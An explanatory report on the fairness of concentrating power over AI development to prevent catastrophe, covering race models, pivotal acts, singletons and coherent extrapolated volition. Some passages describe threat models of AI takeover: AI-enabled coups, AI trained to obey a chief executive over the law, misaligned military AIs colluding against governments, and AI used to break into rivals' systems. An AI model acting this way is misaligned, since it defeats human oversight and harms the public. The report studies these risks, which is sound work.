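# The fairness of concentrating power to prevent unsafe AI development

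## What actions are at issue, and what would make one fair?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who fear the consequences think that one developer, or a government behind one, should use its lead to absorb, hold back or shut down the others before any of them builds something catastrophic. Critics warn that this would give one company or state more power than anyone should have. The dispute is partly about what would work and partly about what would be fair to the rivals who would have to stop and to everyone else who would live with the result.

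A power-concentrating action reduces the number of actors able to build or control the most advanced AI, and gives more power to whoever takes it or to a small group. Usually only an actor in a dominant position can take such an action. An actor is dominant if its lead in technology, money, inputs or law is so large that rivals cannot effectively resist when it uses that lead. This report considers actions meant to prevent unsafe AI development, which means building AI in a way that puts people outside the project at serious risk of catastrophe.

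Such plans are driven by fear of superintelligence, AI that greatly outstrips humans in general cognitive ability. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume for the sake of argument that it could arrive this century and ask what policy should follow. They count human extinction among the possible outcomes and think a race would raise the risk. Developers who each want to be first have reason to spend less on safety research, skip the delays that testing requires and avoid any control method that slows their system down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors to the dangers. A system that escaped its maker's control would harm others besides its maker, so everyone's safety could come to depend on the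 least careful developer able to build one.

Bostrom and colleagues mention two kinds of remedy. Governments could strengthen existing international institutions. Alternatively, the world could favour a path of development that gives some actor a decisive lead. That actor could use its lead "if necessary, to stabilize the world", either by centralising control of the dangerous technology or by watching closely enough to intercept anyone about to use it destructively. Most of the plans at issue here derive from the second remedy.

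### The range of actions

These actions differ in how far a rival can refuse, and in the mildest case the rival volunteers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also pledged in the charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", which is slightly at odds with a promise that would reduce two competing projects to one. The promise to step aside no longer appears in the principles OpenAI adopted in April 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,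 wrote that month that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was for nobody to have the ring.

More commonly, the leader approaches a rival and buys it or merges with it. The rival's owners have to agree, but its staff and customers don't. The leader can also outbid a rival for chips and engineers without the rival's agreement. The rival keeps its legal right to carry on with whatever it can still afford, which may be very little if chips are scarce enough.

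Lobbying for rules that a rival cannot meet is harsher, because those rules have the force of law. It is also harder for outsiders to judge, because a costly testing requirement may be necessary for safety and still ruin every company except the ones that proposed it. Leading companies can also write standards without the state. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by those three companies for their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

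Another action is a joint slowdown. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one in September 2026, amid deep suspicion of the companies' motives. Whether a slowdown concentrates power depends on whom it binds. If the leaders slow only themselves, their followers catch up and power becomes less concentrated, but if they persuade governments to hold everyone at their present places, the leaders stay in front. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. It would restrain the leaders as well, but would give whoever enforced it a good deal of power.

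In a state-run single project, a government merges the laboratories in its jurisdiction, or backs one and forbids the rest. It may pay the owners, but they cannot refuse. Foreign developers are not bound by its laws and may speed up in response.

Forcible shutdown is the harshest action. A law could authorize it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California proposals that include emergency shutdowns. Critics worry most about a version with no legal basis, in which a company uses its own AI to break into rivals' computers, wreck their hardware or threaten them until they stop.

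The order is rough, since a friendly merger that permanently ends all competition could harm the public more than a lawful one-month shutdown of one laboratory.

### Pivotal act, decisive strategic advantage, singleton

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, introduced the term "pivotal act". His definition, now hosted on the discussion site LessWrong, covers actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". He deliberately kept the definition narrow and asked others not to broaden it. He illustrates it with a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that improved even odds of drawing a red ace by a single percentage point would be well worth having, but it would not count as pivotal. One of his examples, which involves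 no interference with a rival's property, is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed so that they can work on AI safety without hurry. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events.

The term "pivotal act" is now used more loosely. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, defines it as a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) prefers that this change come from many acts by many people and institutions. Other writers apply the term to anything that would delay AGI by some years or decades, which Raemon (2022) criticises in *Pivotal acts means something specific*. In the discussion under that post, one defender of the strict sense allows that a delay can qualify if somebody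 also has a plan for using the extra years to reach a lasting solution. A sceptic there would drop the term, because engineers make nuclear power plants safe through many layers of precaution and seldom through one heroic intervention. The defender replies that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process avoids that outcome. Their disagreement matters for fairness because people who believe only one decisive act can help will see little point in asking many parties for consent.

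A pivotal act raises the question of fairness most sharply when it is a single action, usually done with powerful AI, meant to end the danger that anyone else will build catastrophic AI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on the rest of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the standard changes over time, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the holder may need to be safe from every counter-attack. A dominant market position falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, since a company able to buy every competitor in its country might still have to obey a local judge.

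A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says it could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that separate powers may be unable to solve. The first drawback he gives is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." Today a badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton, and surveillance might keep it in power forever. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could choose whether to create a singleton, and much of the unease about pivotal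 acts comes from having to trust that choice.

### Who stands to gain or lose

The actor nearly always gains, whatever its reasons, and for that reason its account of those reasons deserves scrutiny. The others have mixed interests:

- Rival developers lose their projects, their future income and their say over how the technology turns out. If the danger was real, they also escape it.
- Their staff may find work with the winner, on the winner's terms. Investors cannot take their money out of a closed laboratory so easily, and the sums are large: Hashim and colleagues put Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing in November 2026 at $1.3 trillion.
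- Users may get a safer product. They lose the ability to leave for another one.
- Countries without leading developers would be spared a race they have no part in. They could also lose any prospect of building such systems themselves, and depend on a foreign company or government for them.
- Everyone exposed to the risk has the most to gain if the action works, and would then live under whoever carried it out. Delay has a price for them as well. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could greatly lengthen human lives, which makes the date of its arrival matter to people who are already old or ill.
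- Future people have perhaps the largest stake, since either extinction or a permanent bad regime would fall on them. They cannot bargain or object.

Everyone who is neither the actor nor a rival developer is an outsider to the action. Outsiders vastly outnumber the parties to any deal.

### Fair, good on balance, lawful

An action can be unfair and still be the right thing to do. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a case in which you can save either five people or one other person, but not all six. He argues that the only fair way to choose is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five without tossing it because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Similarly, a developer who argues that shutting down a rival would prevent a catastrophe has given a reason for doing it, possibly a sufficient one, but has not yet answered the rival's complaint of unfair treatment.

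An action can be fair without making anyone safer. A ban that treated every developer alike might be fair among them but protect nobody if it drove their work into hiding.

Lawfulness is different from both, and it varies by place and over time. Two companies may want a merger that competition law forbids. A legislature may give officials the power to close a laboratory without a hearing, and the closure could then be lawful but unfair.

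### Fair shares and fair procedure

For Broome, fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason for a person to receive some good, where that reason is also a duty owed to the person. It may come from need, a right, a debt of gratitude or something else. Piller (2017), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that this is a weak requirement, because it concerns only how people are treated relative to one another. If two people have equal claims to a medicine and neither gets any, both have been treated perfectly fairly, though a separate moral requirement says they ought to get it. When there is only one dose, holding a lottery is fairer than handing the dose to one of them, because each has the same chance, but less fair than withholding it, because one person still gets the whole dose and the other gets none.

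Suppose two developers have equal claims to build advanced AI, but the world can safely bear only one such project. Stopping both would be perfectly fair between them. Drawing lots would be less fair, and letting the richer company proceed just because it can would be less fair still. The case is more realistic than it sounds because, as Piller observes, competing firms and states may prefer that nobody receives a prize to seeing the other side win it.

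Real claims are seldom equal, and Broome would give even a weaker claim some chance in a weighted lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds that implausible. If one person needs a drug to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, Hooker asks why we should run even a one-in-a-thousand risk of giving it to the second person. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery when claims are so unequal, since satisfying the stronger claim is then the less unfair course. When weighed against other people's claim not to be killed, a careless developer's wish to continue looks much more like the need to save a finger than the need to save a life.

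Broome's formula doesn't specify what the claims are to, which matters a good deal here. A developer may well have a claim to run a lawful business, but it is much harder to see how it could have a claim to risk strangers' lives. Even if fairness permits stopping the developer, nothing in the formula entitles the company that stops it to take over the developer's customers, staff and influence.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* describes three types of procedural justice distinguished by John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Perfect procedural justice guarantees a just result, as when the person who cuts the cake takes the last slice. A criminal trial is the usual example of imperfect procedural justice, because there is a right answer and the procedure usually, but not always, reaches it. In pure procedural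 justice, the procedure alone makes the result fair, as with a coin toss before a game in which neither team had a prior claim to start.

Deciding which AI projects are too dangerous to continue resembles a trial, because there is a fact about how dangerous each project is but no sure way to find it. Giving developers a chance to answer the charge can therefore make the decision more accurate. It also matters in itself, since a procedure can treat people justly or unjustly whatever it decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites social psychology research in which people often cared more about whether an institution treated them fairly than about the outcome.

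### Three tests for the use of power

Fair shares and fair procedure do not settle who may decide. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes up that question in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on the power people exercise through AI systems such as search engines and chatbots. He measures one party's power over others by its degree (how much the party can do to them), its scope (how much of their lives the power reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). A decisive strategic advantage would give its holder extreme power by all three measures.

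He argues that power of this kind faces objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, whatever its purpose. These objections hold even when the powerful behave well. This concern is close to what philosophers call domination, which is being subject to another's power to interfere at will. Good results might outweigh the objections, but a use of power has to pass three tests to answer them fully.

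The "what" test is whether the power serves justified ends. Preventing a catastrophe qualifies if the threat is real and the action would reduce it. The "how" test is whether those who hold the power follow proper procedures. They must treat like cases alike, give reasons that people can understand, let people contest decisions, and accept review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. Secret sabotage fails almost all of these requirements, while a state licensing scheme with appeals could meet them. The "who" test is whether the people deciding have the authority to decide. Lazar thinks that the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from those people.

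Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that could support their contact tracers, at some loss of privacy. The apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google controlled, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, and he sets aside whether the companies struck the right balance. A laboratory that relied on its own engineers' risk assessment to shut down a competitor would face the same objection, even if the assessment was correct.

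## Would fewer AI developers make AI safer?

Everyone who defends concentrating power on safety grounds relies on the factual claim that a catastrophe is less likely when fewer developers are racing. Most mathematical models of AI races support this claim, but they measure only the risk that a developer in a hurry builds a disastrous system. They leave out what the last remaining developer might do with its position, which is what critics of these plans fear most.

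### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

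A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ = 1, a team that abandons all its precautions gains an advantage as large as the skill gap between the best possible team and the worst. If µ is much larger, skipping precautions gains little by comparison.

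In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

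When µ and e both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with no rivals would take full precautions, because it would win regardless. Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula contains only the product of the two. With four teams and e = 1, the risk is 75%. Merging them into two teams or halving their enmity would lower it to 50%.

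The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can take precautions, while weak teams take risks with safety. The strongest team still wins, but sometimes all the teams are weak, so the winner has taken those risks.

If every developer's capability is public, the outcome depends on ∆, the leader's margin over the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆. Winning would then be worth about s − ∆ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e measures how much it minds a rival winning. The runner-up has no reason to cut its safety that far as long as s is no more than ∆/e, so the leader sets s at exactly that level and takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow.

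With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Today's situation is therefore much more like the case of public capabilities and a narrow lead.

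Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an exception and recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

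Two features of the model limit what it can justify. First, it assumes that any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe, so a lone team always is. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence at any speed, a single project could fail as badly as five. Second, the race ends with the first AI. Defenders of pivotal acts often worry that after a careful leader succeeds, a careless follower will build something catastrophic the next year, and the model doesn't cover that danger. It does imply that a leader whose margin is at least e will take full precautions while every rival is still racing. A developer in a dominant position may already have that margin, in which case it wouldn't need to remove its rivals in order to be cautious itself.

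### What later models add

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by analysing market structure. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they assume that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first and that AGI could be catastrophic if a firm develops or deploys it unsafely. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

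There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected harm of AGI to the firms themselves outweighs its expected benefit to them, yet they race to build it anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a similar result: if recklessness gives a large enough advantage, rational developers will be reckless even when they all fear being wiped out far more than they value winning.

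Whether restricting chips makes AGI safer also depends on the critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it less dangerous when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can put resources into safety as well as speed, but more dangerous when there are more. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

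This is good evidence for consolidation, with some qualifications. The result about the number of firms assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed, so it applies best to a merger that keeps every chip and engineer at work. Destroying a rival's hardware would reduce those resources as well as the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find merit in a cautious public project, which would add a developer, so safety must also depend on who the developers are and what they want.

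Removing competition would not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: competition with rivals, the developer's impatience for future rewards, and the fact that much of the risk falls on others. Merging all the developers would end the competition, but the merged company could still be impatient, and outsiders would still bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

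Rivals may also be able to restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can pause, race at full speed or develop at any pace in between. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level and only slightly ahead of safety research, they can both pause until it catches up, but if they are far ahead, they race. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

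In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make this mutual restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict the 2013 warning about information, probably because teams in the older model choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas firms that can watch each other over time can pause on condition that the other does too. Policies that reveal capabilities therefore look helpful when firms can respond to each other over time, but dangerous when they cannot.

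There is less experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, under three different levels of maximum risk. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, whereas the runner-up in the 2013 model gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. A dominant developer that pulls away from its rivals without stopping them could therefore make them more dangerous. The experiment also has limits, since the risks fell on the player who took them and no disaster could strike everyone.

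### The danger from the winner

None of these models includes what the winner does with its power once its AI works. This omission biases them towards consolidation, because a single developer lacks the checks that competition provides. Competitors can test a company's safety claims and expose false ones. Its engineers can leave for another laboratory, and a government that dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere.

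Power is still fairly spread out compared with what AI might allow. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1%. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that AI could remove this check by replacing these people. They worry about AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the systems most useful for a coup. Successfully concentrating power makes access more exclusive, whatever the motive. One of their proposed remedies is to empower several actors.

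A position with so much power would also attract people who want power for its own sake. A founder may take control to prevent a catastrophe and then lose it to a colleague with different goals.

If only one developer remains, everyone depends on its judgement. When several laboratories use different methods, a mistake at one can warn the others, if the world survives it. If the first serious failure is fatal, extra laboratories only add chances of failure. Much of the disagreement about how many developers there should be depends on whether people expect to survive the first serious accident and learn from it.

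A recent estimate suggests how large the danger from the winner might be. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a November article for the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people have solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The author, who posts as nonplus, combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges, so the 23% is best read as one informed person's considered guess.

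By nonplus's estimate, more than half of this risk comes from scenarios in which a head of government takes part. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios led by a company head alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. This is somewhat reassuring about a private company that buys out its rivals, but much less so about a single state-run project, which would put the company and the government that should restrain it on the same side.

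The estimates don't show how much a particular merger or shutdown would add to the risk, and they don't cover worlds in which alignment fails. Since that failure is the main fear behind these plans, readers can't simply weigh the 23% against an estimate of catastrophe.

Cotra thinks a government might not be able to stop a company if AI research speeds up fast enough. A lead of a few months is small today, but it could become an enormous gap in capability once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Police and armed forces might then depend on the company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive over the normal chain of command, the chief executive would control the government's own systems. The company could also withhold its AI from sale and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

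The 8% estimate depends on officials noticing in time and still being able to act. That is plausible in a slow transition, since a state can cut off the buildings, electricity and bank accounts that companies need. It is less plausible in a very fast one. Cotra gives no probability, but the argument implies that someone could gain extreme power by staying ahead at the right moment, without attacking a rival.

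### One AI or many

Some people conclude that the safest course is to spread AI as widely as possible. The technologist Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk, drawing on family stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly and that defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to it. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a singleton, whose safety depends on impeccable design by whoever builds it first, with a plural world, whose safety comes from billions of capable people and from systems that check one another. Naam concedes that a plural world would suffer accidents and malicious use, as happened with the printing press and the internet. But he argues that plural societies have the better record, so the burden of proof falls on those who say AI is different.

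The record is real, but it comes from technologies that could not destroy everyone at once. Having many AIs may also provide less variety than it seems to, because, as Cotra notes, developers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways. Checks and balances fail if the parties find it easier to collude than to restrain each other. For example, if training leaves the AIs that run the American and Chinese armed forces badly misaligned, those AIs could cooperate against both governments even if their goals differ.

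*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), forcefully argues the opposite. It compares advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. It argues that each new owner of AI that can improve itself and invent weapons could do extraordinary harm, and that stopping all of them would require surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold concentrated power anyway.

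The post also disputes the saying that power corrupts. The author blames much of past rulers' cruelty on their fear of overthrow, their flattering advisers and their need for their subjects' labour. Leopold II's abuses in the Congo served the rubber trade, and many deaths under dictatorships came from incompetence more than malice. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, well informed and so rich that generosity would require almost no sacrifice. The author therefore thinks that "secure power purifies", and estimates a 90–99% chance of good or very good long-term results and a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible outcome.

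The author admits that these numbers come from psychological reasoning rather than cases, since no human being has ever held power of this kind. The post's list of risks also raises a serious objection to its own conclusion. The first risk is that horrible people win control, because competition for power favours bad individuals and makes them worse, and whoever ends up secure will have just won that competition. The author calls single rule the best of several bad options, and thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person.

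Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* looks for a middle course by modelling what happens as more people share control of the future. Each extra person adds to the diversity of moral views but might be a "destroyer", someone motivated to ruin a great deal. In one version, adding powerholders remains worthwhile up to about ten thousand, far more people than lead any single company. The author thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone, and concludes that coups by small groups are especially important to prevent.

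Even a pause that binds every developer might leave one actor in control. In a debate shared by the Lifeboat Foundation, Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, argued that a pause on superintelligence would make a singleton more likely. Yudkowsky, who shares many of Miller's long-term goals, wants an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. A ban could lead to a singleton because its enforcer would need to monitor every large data centre and overpower anyone who defects, which would leave it well placed to break the ban itself. Joint enforcement by several countries would reduce that danger but be somewhat slower and less reliable.

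### Lower total risk, and no milder way

Defenders of an action that concentrates power have to show that it lowers total risk, not just the risk from rival developers. Total risk also includes accidents at the remaining developer and the chance that a few people gain lasting control. Rule by a few must count for something, though how much it should count relative to extinction is a question about welfare.

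The total risk also includes the dangers of getting to fewer developers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a US race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if superintelligence provides a decisive military advantage, which is the assumption used to justify the race. A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to start a war first, haste raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and victory would undermine liberal democracy at home. Companies that expect a competitor to shut them down may hurry for similar reasons.

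Lowering total risk is not enough to make concentrating AI development fair. Rivals who lose their projects can fairly object if something less drastic would have worked as well, so concentration must do better than the best milder action, not just better than an unrestrained race. This is the necessity condition. In the 2013 model with four teams, a merger fails this condition because halving the teams' enmity would achieve at least as much.

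There are several milder actions to consider:

- A company can commit itself to slower and safer development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should respond by slowing down too, if they believe the commitment.
- A go-between can arrange deals in which laboratories share computing power and data. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would charge them a fee that covers the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress, and would exclude cheats from later deals.
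- The law can restrain the leader directly. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with a third party to verify both.

Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who favour racing neglect alternatives to it, and the same is often true of people who favour taking over the race. But milder actions can fail too. Commitments are worthless if nobody believes them, and anyone brokering cooperation between developers has to start before capabilities advance too quickly. A merger that would actually happen works better than a treaty that no government will sign. Someone who expects disaster within months can reasonably reject a remedy that takes years, but then has to defend the forecast.

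The condition also applies to each rival separately. One reckless laboratory does not make it necessary to absorb a careful one that would accept inspections. The condition applies over time as well. If rivals are dangerous only because safety research lags behind, a pause until it catches up would be enough, without a permanent takeover.

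## Does taking control wrong people even if they are then treated well?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about where AI would lead. He expected some AI to become able to improve itself and gain enormous capability, over a period that might be a week or two years. He thought that, by default, researchers with a shallow understanding of their work would build this AI, and its values would not be humanity's. He wanted careful researchers to build a "Friendly" AI first. He denied that this amounted to declaring total war on everyone else, because the builders would not give the AI their own values. They would have it work out what the whole human species would want on reflection.

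Hanson replied in the comments that these would still be aims Yudkowsky had picked. The aims might be superior, he said, but many people would not be grateful to be placed under such an AI's control and would see the attempt to build it as "an act of war against them".

Yudkowsky answered that carrying out everyone's considered wishes was "the substance of my attempt to be fair". He compared someone who chooses to share a pie three ways with someone who takes it all. Both do what they want, he argued, but the first behaves much better. He added that, by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

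Yudkowsky defended what the AI would do once it had control, whereas Hanson objected to being brought under its control at all. An objection to how the AI would use its control and an objection to its taking control may need separate answers.

### What everyone would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's proposal is called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is roughly what he would choose if he knew better. The AI would predict the volitions of all living people by asking what they would want under four conditions:

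- They knew more. Fred would then ask for box B.
- They thought faster, and so found better ways to get what they want.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified at himself. The AI would not count his wish to kill.
- They had "grown up farther together", because people form their views in company and not alone in a padded cell.

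The AI would then look for agreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by a hostile AI, so the AI should prevent that. People would still differ about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. A majority would not always prevail, since a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The 2004 version also required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky doubted that rule within days, because anything that makes change difficult also makes the programmers' mistakes difficult to correct.

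CEV is meant only as a starting point. Humanity's combined volition could rewrite the system, replace it with a legislature or a constitution, or shut it down.

The claim to fairness rests on how little the builders take for themselves. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines Dennis, who thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky replies that anybody may advise the programmers, but that he will delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it, so nobody can recommend himself. He also asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and resolves to do the same. He would want them to include everyone in the extrapolation, and he thinks they would want the same of him, since neither side could persuade the other to include only its opponents.

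This is a serious argument for equal treatment because it gives people who disagree about almost everything a reason to prefer the same rule, provided they accept that somebody will build the AI.

### Who may hold the knife

*The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written for people who kept asking Yudkowsky "Friendly to who?", describes three strangers who find a pie in a forest. Yancy proposes equal thirds, but Zaire claims half because he is hungry. Xannon suggests averaging everyone's proposals, which would give Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each. Zaire rejects that too, since his theory of fairness would get only one vote in three. Any method of settling the dispute, even a fair one, can itself be disputed as unfair.

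Yancy thinks the regress should stop at once because fairness is symmetry, which requires equal thirds whether or not Zaire agrees. Zaire replies that whoever forms the committee to define "fair" has already won.

Yancy is right that an equal division doesn't become unfair just because somebody rejects it. Otherwise the greediest person present would have a veto. But the story leaves out most of what worried Hanson. All three strangers are in the clearing, none of them is strong enough to impose a division on the others, and nobody owns the pie. A commenter called Constant objected to the last assumption, because somebody must have baked the pie recently and has a better claim to it than any of the strangers. Many people likewise already have claims on the future through their governments, property, votes and plans. An AI that gave everyone equal influence would take some from everyone who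 now has more than an equal share.

A commenter on Arbital makes a similar objection. Someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow, and did not want to be a jerk about it, could redistribute all resources equally or leave everything as it was, and people could justifiably object to either. The commenter also doubts that equal weights would stop researchers, investors and regulators fighting over AI, because almost every one of them would lose much of their influence.

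Whoever chooses the rule for combining wishes therefore has a lot of power, even if the rule looks impartial. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A note added to Arbital in 2023 shows how badly one proposed rule could go wrong. Parties with conflicting views would bargain, and if they failed to agree, each would have a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this would reward malice. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. They could demand the whole future in exchange for giving up their 1% chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky accepted the objection, and added that anyone who might miss it, perhaps including himself, could not be relied on to implement CEV.

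When one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the others don't have to trust the cutter, because they can see the slices and choose first. People outside an AI project couldn't check its predictions of what billions of people would want on reflection, so they would have to trust the builders.

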